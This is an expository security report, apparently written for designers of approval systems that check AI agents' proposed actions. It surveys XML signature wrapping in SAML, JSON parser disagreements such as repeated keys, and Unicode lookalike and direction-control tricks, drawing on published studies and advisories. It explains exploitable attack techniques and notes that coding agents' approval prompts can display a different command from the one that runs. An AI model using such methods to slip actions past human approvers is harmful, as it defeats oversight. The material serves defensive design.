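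Eucalyptus, open-source software for private clouds, copied Amazon's interface but had its own code, which the researchers could read. It rejected duplicate identifiers and validated each message against a schema of the permitted structure. But it never checked that the body it executed was the one with the signed identifier, so wrapping worked there as well. In the Eucalyptus bug report, *SOAP interfaces are vulnerable to XML Signature Element Wrapping attacks*, Soman attributes the flaw to verification logic decoupled from the application logic that uses the elements.

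A sensible check would compare the identifiers and also require them to be unique. Amazon did only the first, and Eucalyptus did only the second.

### Fourteen single sign-on systems, 2012

With *single sign-on*, an employee logs in once with an identity provider, which then confirms the employee's identity to other services. Many companies use SAML, an XML format, for this. The provider signs an *assertion*, a statement such as "this user is Alice", and the employee's own browser sends it to the service. The signature is meant to stop the employee from changing the name on the way.

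In 2012 the same group, Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues, published a wider test in *On Breaking SAML*. They examined 14 SAML frameworks and services over 18 months, including products from IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce. They assumed a fairly weak attacker, who cannot intercept encrypted traffic or forge signatures and has only one signed message, which may have expired. An ordinary user of the identity provider receives such a message at every login.

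The researchers worked through the possible arrangements of the original assertion, a false assertion and the signature, placing each beside or inside the others. An attack succeeded if the service based its login decision on the false assertion. They also tested messages without a signature.

| Result | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Failed on wrapping only | Guanxi, Higgins, IBM XS40, OIOSAML, OneLogin, OpenAM, OpenSAML, Salesforce, WSO2 |
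| Failed on wrapping and on missing signatures | Apache Axis2, JOSSO |
| Failed on missing signatures only | OpenAthens |
| Passed every test | Microsoft's Windows Identity Foundation, SimpleSAMLphp |

Eleven of the 14 were therefore open to wrapping, and only two passed every test. Signing the whole message did not protect Guanxi, JOSSO or WSO2, which all accepted a new message built around the signed one.

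OpenSAML compared the identifiers and rejected duplicates, while Amazon and Eucalyptus each did only one of the two. The attack still succeeded because a bug made the library that looked for duplicates skip parts of the message where the schema allowed arbitrary content. The Java and C++ versions of that library also returned different elements when two had the same identifier.

Salesforce responded to the report by accepting only messages with one assertion. The researchers tested this repair by hand, found no way around it and at first considered the interface secure. A few months later, they ran an automated tool they had since built, and it found a position for the original assertion that the new rule did not cover. The manual tests had missed this flaw even though both the researchers and Salesforce already knew the code was at risk. Salesforce then added another countermeasure, which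 stopped all the researchers' attacks.

SimpleSAMLphp's source code showed why it had passed. It copies each assertion into a separate document tree, checks that the signature inside refers to the root of that tree, and verifies the signature there. It then processes only assertions that pass these checks, so it never has to search the original message for the verified part.

Somorovsky and colleagues generalize this. They divide the service into a verifier and a module that reads the claims, and they count an attack as successful if the service bases a login decision on the false assertion. If the verifier forwards only the parts it hashed, the false assertion can reach the module only with a valid signature of its own, so the attacker has to break the signature scheme.

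Some services need the rest of the message too. For these, the verifier can choose a random value of *l* bits, attach it to the signed element, and pass on both the full message and the value. The second module accepts only an assertion with that value attached. The attacker now has to forge a signature or guess the value, and the probability of success is at most

max(p, 2⁻ˡ)

where *p* is the probability of breaking the signature scheme. With 128 random bits, guessing is hopeless. In practice the SAML schema did not allow the extra attribute, so the researchers suggested putting the value in a type of XML node that the schema ignores.

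### Two parsers in ruby-saml, 2025

When GitHub was considering switching its own logins to ruby-saml, an open-source SAML library that many products use, it paid outside researchers to examine the library. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone*, published in March 2025, describes two ways that anyone with one valid signature from an organization's identity provider could log in as any user of that organization. GitHub confirmed that an attack worked against GitLab, a competing code-hosting product.

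The library used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, in the same verification function. Nokogiri was apparently added later because REXML could not canonicalize. GitHub Security Lab explains in its advisory that the two parsers could build entirely different document structures from the same input, so the same search could return different elements.

The function mixed their results. With N for what Nokogiri found and R for what REXML found, it checked that

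H(C(E_N)) = h_R  and  Verify(pk, C(S_N), σ_R) = true

In an ordinary message, h_R is the digest inside the signed block S_N, and the two checks link the assertion to the signature. If the parsers find different signature elements, h_R can come from an unsigned block. The hash check then passes because the digest was made to match the false assertion, and the signature check passes because it verifies a genuine block unrelated to that assertion.

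GitHub regards the missing link as the more fundamental fault and the parser differential as the means of exploiting it. The function already had the block whose signature it had verified. If it had read the digest from that block, it would have been secure in this case even with two parsers.

A researcher known as ahacker1 reported the first flaw on 4 November 2024. Eight days later, GitHub's Peter Stöckli found the second, which made the planned fix for the first useless. Removing one parser would have broken software that depended on the library, so the maintainer looked for a compatible fix and kept both parsers in version 1.18.0, released on 12 March 2025, four months after the first report. Checking for parser errors would have stopped at least one of the attacks, but Nokogiri only recorded these errors in a list and left the calling program to check it.

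### A canonicalizer that returned nothing

A second patched version of ruby-saml, 1.12.4, was less successful. It rejected malformed documents and documents with their own type definitions, both of which the known attacks had used. *The Fragile Lock*, which Zakhar Fedotkin of the security company PortSwigger presented in December 2025, used this version as an example of why incremental repairs fail. The two parsers still disagreed about other features of XML, and Fedotkin found a new way past the signature check. Cybersecurity Help's *Two authentication bypass vulnerabilities in SAML-Toolkits SAML SSO for Ruby* (2025) attributes one of the resulting vulnerability entries to an incomplete repair of a flaw from March.

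The other entry, *CVE-2025-66568 Detail* in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), concerns canonicalization itself. The widely used library libxml2 cannot canonicalize some well-formed XML input and reports an error. According to the entry, the result may then be an empty string, and ruby-saml computed the digest of that string as though canonicalization had succeeded.

Every element that triggered the error had an empty string as its canonical form, and therefore the same digest, whichever user it named. This is the more dangerous of the two ways a canonical form can fail, because the digests match regardless of what the assertion contains.

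The fix is to reject the document when canonicalization returns an error. Version 1.18.0 of ruby-saml, available since March, already did this. The same fault affected php-saml and xmlseclibs, a signature library for PHP, but not the XMLSec Library or Shibboleth's xmlsectool. SimpleSAMLphp, one of the two systems that had passed every test in 2012, relied on xmlseclibs. SimpleSAMLphp's *Signature bypass vulnerability* (2025) tells administrators to update either the program or just that library. SimpleSAMLphp's design had not become worse since 2012, but it depended on a canonicalizer that did not report failure clearly enough.

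A canonicalizer can also return the wrong text without reporting an error. In *CVE-2025-54419*, Trojanowska-Korepta (2026) traces a login flaw in the JavaScript library Node-SAML to the combination of a parser differential and a canonicalizer that didn't follow the specification for one rare type of XML node.

### Stricter input and a second library

GitHub used the repaired ruby-saml together with a SAML schema it wrote to be stricter than the official one. The official schema permits structures that hardly any identity provider uses, including places for arbitrary content where an attacker can put a signed element. GitHub started from the messages of two providers that accounted for nearly 85% of its single sign-on traffic, ran its schema against live traffic without enforcing it, and added back only the structures that appeared in that traffic. The final version accepts exactly one assertion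 and allows signatures only where GitHub expects them. GitHub also rejects document type definitions, which it had never seen a provider use.

GitHub then ran its old SAML code alongside ruby-saml and accepted a login only if both agreed. An attacker now needs a flaw in each library that works on the same message, and any disagreement alerts GitHub's engineers to an input worth studying. However, running both libraries doubles the maintenance and exposes more parsing code to attack, for instance through memory errors. Such a comparison also needs to cover the user name that each library extracts, since both could accept a message but extract different users from it.

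### How much the cases prove

Wrapping flaws occur in widely used code written and reviewed by competent people. They also return after repairs, as they did at Amazon and Salesforce. The identity software authentik fixed one in version 2025.12.4 and another in 2025.12.6. authentik's *CVE-2026-47201* describes the later flaw, in which the software verified the signature on one assertion and read the user's identity from another. WorkOS, a vendor of login software, reports essentially the same mistake in the code of OneUptime, an unrelated product, and considers it a structural problem in how people build SAML. In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18092* (2026) recorded the mistake again in a Perl library that searched the whole document for the user's identity instead of only the signed part.

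These reports don't show how often libraries fail, because people publish an advisory when a library fails but seldom when it passes, and nobody knows how many libraries researchers examined without finding a flaw. The 2012 study comes closest to giving a failure rate, because it also counted the systems that passed. But it tested 14 prominent systems, not a random sample, and its figure of 11 failures out of 14 applies only to those systems as they were then.

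Searching for flaws now takes less effort, so a growing number of reports does not mean that software is getting worse. A researcher at Oblique Security built a test system around Anthropic's Claude Opus that explored SAML software and tried to confirm each suspected flaw with a working attack. Cyber Security News' *Claude AI Finds SAML Security Flaws* reports complete login bypasses in four projects, three of them through signature wrapping.

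Actual harm is also hard to estimate. GitHub knew of no reliable trace that an attack on ruby-saml would leave, and could only recommend looking for logins from unexpected locations. The absence of reported break-ins is therefore weak evidence that none took place. All of these failures required a deliberately constructed message, so they are little help in estimating how often programs accidentally disagree over ordinary messages. Controlled comparisons of parsers are better suited to that question.

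Part of the problem is specific to XML, where signatures can be moved and can refer to content by identifier. An approval system that signs a single JSON call avoids much of this. Most of the cases support Bormann's view that much of the trouble lay in what a signature covers, because the canonicalizer worked correctly at Amazon and in the 2012 tests. The empty string and the Node-SAML flaw are exceptions. A JSON system can still repeat the central mistake, as the executor that read payment details from separate database columns did. Somorovsky and colleagues wrote that conflicting views of a document can arise in any data format.

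### Use only what the verifier returned

The most useful repair is to have the verifier return the verified payment, or an error, instead of true or false. A caller that receives only true or false has to find the payment in the message again. DSSE's specification already requires this approach for every message it carries, including JSON, and SimpleSAMLphp passed the 2012 tests by working in much the same way.

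Under this rule, Amazon's interface would have executed the customer's harmless status request, because that was the only body its verifier could have returned. For a message without a signature, the verifier would have returned no body. The rule even helps with the canonicalizer error, as long as the verifier returns the exact text it hashed. The login code would then have received an empty string, found no user name in it and refused the login.

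Returning the element that was hashed would not have protected ruby-saml by itself, because the verifier had hashed the false assertion and compared it with a digest. The verifier therefore has to check the signature on the SignedInfo text first, then read the digest from that same text, compare the element's hash with it, and return the element it hashed. GitHub also calls for a direct connection between content, hash and signature, with all later reading confined to the part that was verified.

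The caller still has to check that it received the right kind of data. In 2012, OneLogin's toolkits let an attacker forge a login from anything the identity provider had signed, including a public description of the provider. PortSwigger's 2025 attack also needed only some other document signed with the same key, rather than a stolen assertion. DSSE guards against this by signing the data's type along with the data. Using a separate key for each purpose also guards against it.

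The rule is hardest to follow when the verifier and the application run on different machines. A gateway at the edge of a company's network may check signatures and forward each valid message whole, so the application behind it cannot determine which element the gateway checked. Somorovsky and colleagues recommend that the gateway delete unsigned content before forwarding the message, keeping only the outer elements that the application needs to navigate it. They stress that the gateway must also delete any unsigned text inside those outer elements, because a false assertion wrapped around the genuine one could otherwise still pass its claims to the application.

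## Controlled tests: programs that read the same data differently

Published flaws such as the one in ruby-saml, whose two XML parsers disagreed, give little idea of how often parsers disagree in general. In *differential testing*, a more systematic approach, researchers feed the same inputs to many programs that should do the same job and compare the results. They don't need to know the right answer in advance, because if two programs differ, either one of them is wrong or the specification allows more than one reading.

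### One repeated key

Suppose a payment call gives the amount twice:

```
{"amount": 1250, "amount": 9000, "currency": "EUR"}
```

Parsers that keep the first value read a payment of 1,250 euros, while those that keep the last value read 9,000. Some parsers reject the text, and a few keep both values.

The definitions of JSON never settled how programs should handle repeated keys. Bray, who later edited the current RFC, wrote on his blog ongoing (2013) that he had only just learned that repeated keys were legal. Of the three definitions at the time, the json.org website didn't mention repeated keys, the RFC then in force advised against them, and the JavaScript standard required programs to keep the last value.

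A programmer can also choose a rule without noticing, because parsers usually store what they read in a table, and the table's design determines whether a later entry replaces an earlier one. Ali and Smith trace a serious Android flaw to this in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*. Android apps come as ZIP archives, which can contain two files with the same name. One of Android's two archive parsers kept the last of these and the other returned the first. Android therefore verified the signature on one file and installed the other, which let an attacker install unsigned code.

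Early comparisons of JSON parsers relied on handmade tests. Nicolas Seriot published more than 300 small test files on seriot.ch (2016), most of which he wrote while reading the specifications. He marked each file as one that parsers must accept, must reject, or may either accept or reject. He then ran parsers from ten programming languages on the files and found no two that behaved alike. But his test program mainly recorded whether a parser accepted a file, so two parsers that read different numbers from the same file, such as 1,250 and 9,000, would get the same result.

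Bishop Fox's *An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities*, a 2021 survey by the security researcher Jake Miller, also looked at the values. Seven of its 49 parsers kept the first value when a key was repeated. One parser could therefore keep the first value and the other the last in at most 294 of the 1,176 possible pairs (7 × 42, a quarter). According to Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), none of the seven is the most common parser in its language. Parsers in a system that uses only the most common ones would therefore rarely disagree about an exactly repeated key. The risk is higher when a team replaces one of them with a faster alternative, which Miller found developers often do.

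### The Berlin study of 22 parsers

*Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers* (Möller, Weißberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Technical University of Berlin, automated the search for parsers that read the same data differently. It tested 22 popular parsers written in C, C++, Java, Python and Rust.

Parsers hold data in different internal structures, which a test can't compare directly, so the researchers had each parser read a text and write it out again as JSON. The outputs can still differ in harmless ways, such as the order of members, so the test has to normalize them before comparing, using a program that is itself a JSON parser with its own bugs.

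Their solution was a vote. Let p_j(x) be what parser j writes after reading the text x. Another parser, p, reads and rewrites all of these outputs:

y_j = p(p_j(x))

If the results y_j are not all identical, p votes that x exposes a discrepancy. The study counts a discrepancy when more than half of the normalizing parsers vote this way. Voting with all 22 would have been slow, so the researchers chose the fastest group of three whose decisions matched those of the full set. The test uses one of the three at a time and holds a full vote only if that one reports a difference.

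The inputs came from a *fuzzer*, a program that generates test cases by altering existing ones. It started with 566 files from the parsers' own test suites and kept the variants that made the parsers run new combinations of code. In 24 hours, 96 copies running in parallel found 29,266 distinct texts that parsers read differently. That number doesn't measure how often parsers read ordinary messages differently, because the fuzzer searches for such differences and a single defect can produce thousands of them.

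The differences fell into eight classes. Of the 231 pairs of parsers, 202 (87%) differed in at least one class. Parsers written in the same language agreed no better than parsers written in different ones.

Several of the differences could change a payment. The Java parser gson drops any member whose value is null, so a program reading its output may apply a default where the sender had deliberately left a value empty. The C parser cJSON cuts a string off at an embedded null character, so a checker using it would check only the beginning of the string. Both behaviors are documented. The worst case was in frozen, a C parser for small devices, which moved the contents of a nested object up into the surrounding object if a name had a certain unusual form. The moved contents could overwrite other data, and Möller and colleagues reported this as a vulnerability.

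Eight of the parsers agreed with one another in every class, as did the two from the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Seriot had found no two alike, but he also tested invalid JSON, which the Berlin study left out. For example, jsmn and jansson are both among the eight, but jsmn accepts strings with raw control characters, which JSON forbids, and jansson rejects them. The study also had no class specifically for repeated keys, so its results do not establish that the eight agree about those.

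The method can also miss differences because it compares what parsers write out, and a program may read a different value from the same parser. Bishop Fox found that json-iterator, a Java parser, returned the first of two values for a repeated key when a program read that key, but wrote out the last.

### The Aalto results

In May 2026, Kivalo and Ginzboorg reported a larger comparison in *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, a one-page poster from Aalto University in Finland. They tested 41 parsers from ten programming languages and two database engines. Their fuzzer started from cases they picked by hand from existing test suites and from known weak points in the JSON specification. They found exploitable discrepancies in 59.7% of the parser pairs, or about 490 pairs if they tested every combination.

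A discrepancy here means that programs produce different outputs from the same malformed or ambiguous JSON, such as different values for the same key. The poster states that attackers could use the discrepancies to get around input validation or authentication, but it doesn't define "exploitable" or explain how the researchers separated exploitable discrepancies from harmless ones. Outsiders therefore can't check the judgment behind the 59.7%. That figure also can't be compared with the 87% from Berlin, which counts differences of any severity but only for valid JSON.

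The second half of the project is better evidence of danger. Kivalo and Ginzboorg audited about 20 open-source projects that used the parsers they had tested, and found three ways around input validation:

- Some rules of ModSecurity, a firewall for web applications, fail to stop a request if the server behind it uses a certain kind of parser.
- A server they do not name checks JSON against a schema, and a request can get past the check depending on which server it goes to next.
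- HAProxy, a program that distributes requests among servers, has functions for reading JSON values. On untrusted data, these usually return different values from the ones the servers behind it read.

In each case, one program checks a request and another carries it out, as in an approval system. Three bypasses in about 20 projects is a lot, though the researchers chose projects that used parsers they already knew well.

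### CouchDB and Go

A repeated key once allowed ordinary users of the database CouchDB to make themselves administrators. CouchDB stores each user account as a JSON document that lists the user's roles, which users must not assign to themselves. Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017) attributes the flaw to the product's two JSON parsers, one written in Erlang and one in JavaScript. If a document listed the roles twice, CouchDB used the last list to decide whether the user could save the document and the first to decide what the new user could do afterwards, according to the team's announcement, archived by Openwall (2017). Combined with another flaw, this let an outsider run commands on the server.

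The flaw affected every earlier version. The developers rated it critical and warned at least one large user, the JavaScript package registry npm, to expect an urgent update. Their fix made the Erlang parser keep the last value, as the JavaScript parser did, so CouchDB's own check and its later decisions used the same roles. But the database still accepted the ambiguous document, so any outside program that parsed the original text and kept the first value would still have read different roles.

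Trail of Bits describes a problem in the standard JSON parser of Go, a language common in server software. Like most parsers, it keeps the last of two repeated keys, but it also ignores capitalization in key names. If a call contains both "amount" and "Amount", Go treats them as the same key and uses whichever comes last, while almost every other parser treats them as two separate keys. This problem matters more than the behavior of the seven uncommon parsers in the Bishop Fox survey because most Go programs use the standard parser.

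Trail of Bits found authentication bypasses of this kind during its audits. In the design it describes, a proxy receives each request and asks an authorization service whether the user may perform the action. The authorization service reads a permitted action in the request and approves it, but the proxy reads a forbidden action in the same text and forwards the request. The audits were paid work for unnamed clients, so there is no way to tell how many systems had the flaw. When the company published its account, Go's standard parser had no setting to turn off either behavior. A proposed second version would reject repeated keys and match names exactly.

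### When a computer can prove that two parsers agree

Parsers that agree on every input tested may still disagree on the next one, and only a proof can rule that out. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) identifies the kinds of format for which a computer can find such a proof.

The problem had already appeared in web certificates. A certificate authority would read a site's full name, including an embedded null character, and approve it. Some browsers stopped reading at the null character, as cJSON does, and accepted the certificate as valid for a different site.

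Their approach, *language-theoretic security*, treats the valid inputs of a program as a formal language, meaning a set of texts that a finite list of rules defines. The list of rules is a *grammar*. Two grammars G and H are equivalent if they define the same set of texts:

L(G) = L(H)

Equivalence is *decidable* for a class of grammars if one algorithm can give the correct answer for every pair of them in finite time.

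The simplest class is the *regular* grammars, whose texts a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. An algorithm can compare two such machines by running them side by side on the same text. If one has m states and the other has n, they can be in at most m × n combinations of states, so the algorithm can check every combination they can reach. The languages differ exactly when, in at least one of those combinations, one machine would accept the text so far and the other would reject it.

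Parsing nested data requires a stronger machine, because the parser must track every open bracket. It keeps them on a stack, which can grow without limit, so the number of combinations is infinite and the simple search may never end. The grammars for such data are called *context-free*. They are *deterministic* if the parser never has more than one possible next step. Equivalence is still decidable for deterministic context-free grammars, but Ali and Smith note that the proof apparently dates only from 1997. No algorithm can decide equivalence for context-free grammars in general.

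| Class of grammar | Example | Is equivalence decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A flat form with a fixed list of fields | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | The syntax of JSON | Yes |
| Context-free in general | Nested "if" statements where an "else" could belong to either | No |
| Context-sensitive | Network messages whose length fields determine where later parts end | No |
| Unrestricted | Formats that can express any computation | No |

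Someone may still be able to prove that two particular parsers for a complicated format agree, but no tool can settle the question for every pair. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that components are secure together only if their parsers are equivalent, and that designers should therefore choose the simplest format that does the job. A shorter article, *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, advises designers to avoid the undecidable classes wherever security depends on parsers agreeing.

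DSSE is only an apparent exception to this rule. It writes the length of each part into the text it signs, but the verifier builds that text only to check the signature and never has to parse it, so two parsers can't disagree about it.

The theorem is only about which texts a grammar allows. A parser that keeps the first amount and one that keeps the last accept the same texts, so they are equivalent by this definition. Ali and Smith call this *weak* equivalence. *Strong* equivalence also requires both grammars to give every text the same structure, and it is decidable for all context-free grammars. The method puts a pair of brackets around the result of every rule, so that the text records how the grammar produced it. Grammars with these brackets are always deterministic, so the algorithm for deterministic grammars can compare them.

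Even strong equivalence does not rule out disagreement over a repeated key. Both parsers can build the same structure, an object with two members named "amount", and then use different members as the amount. Ali and Smith therefore want the grammar to include rules about meaning as well as syntax.

If a payment call has four known fields, a parser can enforce the ban on repeats by tracking which of the four it has already seen. There are at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so a regular grammar can express the ban and the algorithm for regular grammars applies. If a call may contain any field names, the parser has to record every name so far, and no fixed number of states is enough.

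### From a discrepancy to a wrong payment

Most discrepancies cause no harm. Bishop Fox points out that nearly all the odd behaviors in its survey are harmless within a single parser. For a payment to go wrong, the checker and the executor must use parsers that disagree in a way that affects something important, such as the amount. The ambiguous text must also get past the checker and anything after it that could reject the text before it reaches the executor.

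These conditions occur together in ordinary designs. Miller built a demonstration shop in which one service checked each order and another charged for it. When an order gave the quantity twice, the checking service kept the last value and found the order valid. It then forwarded the original text, since rewriting data it had just checked would have seemed unnecessary. Neither service contained an obvious mistake, but the payment service kept the first value, so the customer received goods worth $700 for $300.

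In an approval system, the program that displays the action also reads the data, and it may read it differently from the other programs. Ali and Smith cite research that found the same problem in email. When a message named two senders, some mail programs verified one address and displayed the other.

The studies provide much less evidence about accidents than about attacks. An ordinary program seldom writes a repeated key, because it usually builds an object in memory first, and most such objects can hold only one value per name. A language model writes the JSON of a tool call as text, without that safeguard, but none of these studies measured how often models repeat a key or vary its capitalization. The studies do show that an attacker who can influence the text has many pairs of parsers to exploit, so a designer should not assume that two parsers agree just because both read JSON.

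### Three remedies

Under strict rejection, the checker refuses every ambiguous text, so it doesn't matter how the executor would have read it. Bishop Fox asks parser developers to treat repeated keys as a fatal error, and Trail of Bits considers this the only safe default. Möller and colleagues recommend stricter formats such as I-JSON, which bans repeated keys. The ban also removes a doubt Seriot raised about whether an ordinary JSON parser may reject them, since the JSON RFC requires parsers to accept every grammatical text but mentions that some reject repeated keys.

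Many programmers instead learned to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept, following the advice of Jon Postel, who wrote the specification of the internet protocol TCP. Sassaman and colleagues argue that this advice made programs work together more easily but parse data less consistently, which weakened security. An approval system can be strict with little disruption, since the agent can rewrite a rejected call.

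The check for repeated names has to happen in the parser, because a JSON Schema validator, the usual tool for enforcing a list of fields, receives the data after parsing, when the parser may already have discarded one of the amounts. A schema still helps with the Go problem. A strict parser treats "amount" and "Amount" as different names, so it doesn't detect a repeat, but a schema that forbids unknown fields will reject "Amount". A checker that uses Go's standard parser can't rely on this, because that parser accepts "Amount" as the known field.

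**One shared parser.** Two programs will read a text alike if they use the same version of the same parser with the same settings. Sassaman and colleagues describe Dejector, a filter that checks queries before they reach a PostgreSQL database. Rival filters used a general SQL grammar, which their designers had not proved matched the database's own. Dejector used PostgreSQL's grammar directly, so the filter and the database read queries alike. But this tied Dejector to one version of PostgreSQL's parser, and every database upgrade could make their readings differ.

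A firm can manage this among its own programs, although it is harder if they are written in different languages. It can't choose the parser that its bank uses. Programs can also get different results after parsing, when they use a query to select a value. *Differential Testing Across JSON Query Languages*, a master's thesis at Paderborn University, tests 12 query libraries for such differences.

**Passing on parsed data.** The checker can write a new text from the object it checked and send that to the executor instead of the original. If the object has one amount, the new text does too, so the executor's rule for repeats no longer matters. Like strict rejection, this works when the executor belongs to somebody else and accepts ambiguous text, but it can also work if the checker's own parser is lenient.

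Having the checker rewrite the data works only if it writes exactly what it read, and some parsers don't. The C++ parser rapidjson writes both copies of a repeated key, so the ambiguity remains. If the amount appeared twice, a checker using json-iterator would approve the first value and send the last. One using gson would drop an empty field.

Strict rejection prevents the failures with repeated keys, so the two remedies work well together. The checker refuses repeated and unknown names, then writes a new text from what remains. It has to do this before it asks for approval, because the new text may have a different digest from the original, and both the card and the signature should come from the version that the executor will receive.

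## What a reviewer sees: lookalike and invisible characters

Strict parsing lets the checker and the executor read the same payment from the same text. But the employee who approves the payment reads it on a screen, where two different texts can look the same.

### From bytes to shapes

Unicode, the standard behind nearly all modern text, gives each character a number called a *code point*. A program that displays text turns the bytes into code points, looks up the characters, carries out any control characters and then draws a *glyph*, the shape that the font supplies for each character (Boucher and Anderson, *Trojan Source*, 2023). The Latin letter a is U+0061 and the Cyrillic letter а, used in Russian, is U+0430, but most fonts draw them identically, which makes them *homoglyphs*.

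A hash function works on the bytes, before any of this happens:

```
Latin a       U+0061   byte:  61
Cyrillic а    U+0430   bytes: D0 B0
```

Two payee names that differ only in this letter have different digests, so if an employee approves one, the executor correctly refuses the other. But if the agent proposed the Cyrillic version from the start, the employee sees what looks like the usual supplier and approves it, and effect binding can't correct that. Kodathala and colleagues require distinct actions to give distinct cards, but only a program can tell these two cards apart.

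Some characters have no glyph. The *zero-width non-joiner* keeps two neighboring letters from connecting, which matters in Persian, and the *zero-width joiner* makes letters combine. Between two Latin letters, both usually have no visible effect but still change the digest.

Text can also be displayed in a different order from the one in which it is stored. Computers store text in reading order, and Hebrew and Arabic are read from right to left. When a line mixes directions, the display program uses Unicode's Bidirectional Algorithm to arrange the characters. Writers can change the result with invisible *direction controls*, which can make the stored letters a, b, c appear as c, b, a. Most programs that execute text ignore these controls and follow the stored order.

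### What normalization merges

Unicode also has several ways to write some characters. The ü in "Büro", the memo on the invoice payment, can be a single code point or a u followed by a separate mark for the two dots. Canonical JSON preserves this difference, but *Unicode normalization* removes it.

*Data interference* (2025), a study of how such characters distort linguistic data, distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters with the same abstract meaning but a different appearance, such as ① and 1. A program can apply either kind and leave the result composed or decomposed, which gives four normalization forms:

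| Form | Equivalence | ü becomes | ① becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | Canonical | One code point | ① |
| NFD | Canonical | u and a separate mark | ① |
| NFKC | Compatibility | One code point | 1 |
| NFKD | Compatibility | u and a separate mark | 1 |

None of the four Unicode normalization forms merges Latin a with Cyrillic а, because they are letters of different alphabets. Normalization also leaves joiners and direction controls in place.

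The compatibility forms are too loose for most approval data. For example, they turn 10² into 102. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) recommends NFC for programming languages in which two names should count as the same only if they look the same. It also advises against silently normalizing the contents of strings. An approval system that needs payee names in one form should therefore normalize them before it draws the card and computes the digest, or reject names not already in that form.

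### Spotify's usernames

Several programs may normalize the same name in turn, without knowing whether an earlier one has already done so. This is safe only if the function is *idempotent*, which means that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

Converting text to lowercase has this property. In 2013 the music service Spotify described what happened when its username function turned out not to.

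Spotify allowed usernames in any script and computed a canonical name from each, so that "BigBird" and "bigbird" could not belong to different people. It used a function from Twisted, an open-source library, which followed a published specification under which applying the function twice should give the same result as applying it once. But for certain unusual characters, the function returned capital letters the first time and lowercase letters the second. Registration applied the function once, found that nobody had the resulting name and created the account. The password reset applied it again, which produced another customer's name, and changed that customer's password. When two users reported this on the support forum, the forum's manager challenged one of them to take over his account. Within minutes, the user had changed the password and added a playlist.

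The specification covered only the characters in Unicode 3.2. It called for developers to check the function's output against that version, but not its input. Twisted originally rejected newer characters because a standard Python module raised an error on them. After an upgrade from Python 2.4 to 2.5, the error no longer occurred, and the function returned a wrong answer instead.

Spotify fixed the problem by running its canonicalization function twice and rejecting any name for which the results differed. This check fails closed, and it works whatever the reason for the difference. A payment system has the same weakness if the approval service normalizes a payee's name once and the payment service normalizes it again before looking up the account. A digest of the approved name won't reveal the problem unless the payment service compares it with a digest of the name it looks up.

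### The homograph paper and the skeleton procedure

In 2002, as internet standards bodies prepared to allow web addresses in national alphabets, Gabrilovich and Gontmakher warned in *The Homograph Attack* that many Russian letters were indistinguishable from Latin ones. To demonstrate this, they registered a copy of Microsoft's address with some of the Latin letters replaced by Russian ones. The system's designers had banned many confusing characters, such as variants of the hyphen, but not these, which were ordinary letters of a real alphabet. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher added that most people click on addresses and seldom type them, so the wrong letters would not hinder them. Similarly, an employee can approve a payment without typing the payee's name.

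They considered banning names that mix alphabets and coloring foreign letters. They also suggested that browsers use a map of identical letters to search for collisions with names that others had already registered. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) contains such a map, along with a procedure for using it. The procedure computes a *skeleton* from each string:

1. Put the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen, and swap any that the display mirrors, such as brackets in right-to-left text.
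2. Decompose the text (NFD).
3. Remove the characters that are normally invisible.
4. Replace each remaining character with its *prototype*, one or more characters that stand for everything that looks like it.
5. Decompose the text again.

Two strings X and Y are confusable exactly when skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y). The prototype of Cyrillic а is Latin a, so both letters have the skeleton "a". The prototype of œ is the two-letter sequence "oe".

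A payment program could store the skeletons of all the suppliers a firm already pays. If a new payee has the same skeleton as one of them but a different name, the program warns the employee or refuses the payment. The test works by comparison, so it cannot assess a payee who resembles nobody on the list.

The skeleton must not replace the name. The prototype of the digit 1 is a lowercase l, so the skeleton of the account number ACC-2041 ends in a letter. The Unicode Consortium rules out using skeletons for display or as a normalization. If a system signed the skeleton of a payee's name, one approval would cover every payee whose name looked the same. The digest should cover the exact name, and the skeleton should be used only to trigger a warning. Skeletons can also change with each Unicode version, so a program has to recompute stored ones after an update. The mapping is idempotent today,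 but it was not always idempotent before version 7.0 because of production errors.

Characters can be more or less confusable, but the procedure gives only a yes or no. If X matches Y and Y matches Z, it also matches X with Z, even when X and Z look different. For example, it treats i and the dotless ı as the same because they look alike under an accent. It also misses some matches, such as two ways of writing the Tamil word *shri* that look identical on common systems, because the map starts from single characters. In *ShamFinder* (2019), a study of lookalike web addresses, 28 people judged 30 pairs of characters from Unicode's map. The median rating was "confusing", but the average was slightly lower, so people could evidently tell some pairs apart.

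### Trojan Source and the display of code

Code review is also a kind of approval. A person reads a change to a program and allows it, and a compiler then translates whatever the file contains. Boucher and Anderson showed that direction controls hidden in comments and quoted strings could make the reviewer see a different program from the one the compiler read. Compilers ignore what is inside a comment, but a direction control there also affects how the text after the comment is displayed.

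Boucher and Anderson demonstrated this in 12 languages, including C, Java, Python and SQL. Only the compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, already had any defense. It rejected some direction controls but accepted others, so the demonstration still worked. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket all displayed the misleading version. Functions with lookalike names also worked in ten of the languages, though Rust's compiler printed a warning. The researchers gave the affected companies and projects 99 days to fix the problem before they published, and many of the largest compilers, editors and code sites added defenses. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that coding agents' approval prompts have the same weakness, since the command a person approves may not be the one displayed.

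The simplest fix is to ban direction controls from source code. Boucher and Anderson acknowledge that this penalizes people with legitimate uses for them, and suggest banning only controls that are never closed. The Unicode Consortium opposes a ban altogether. A ban would not solve the problem, because ordinary Hebrew letters can make a line of code misleading without any hidden characters.

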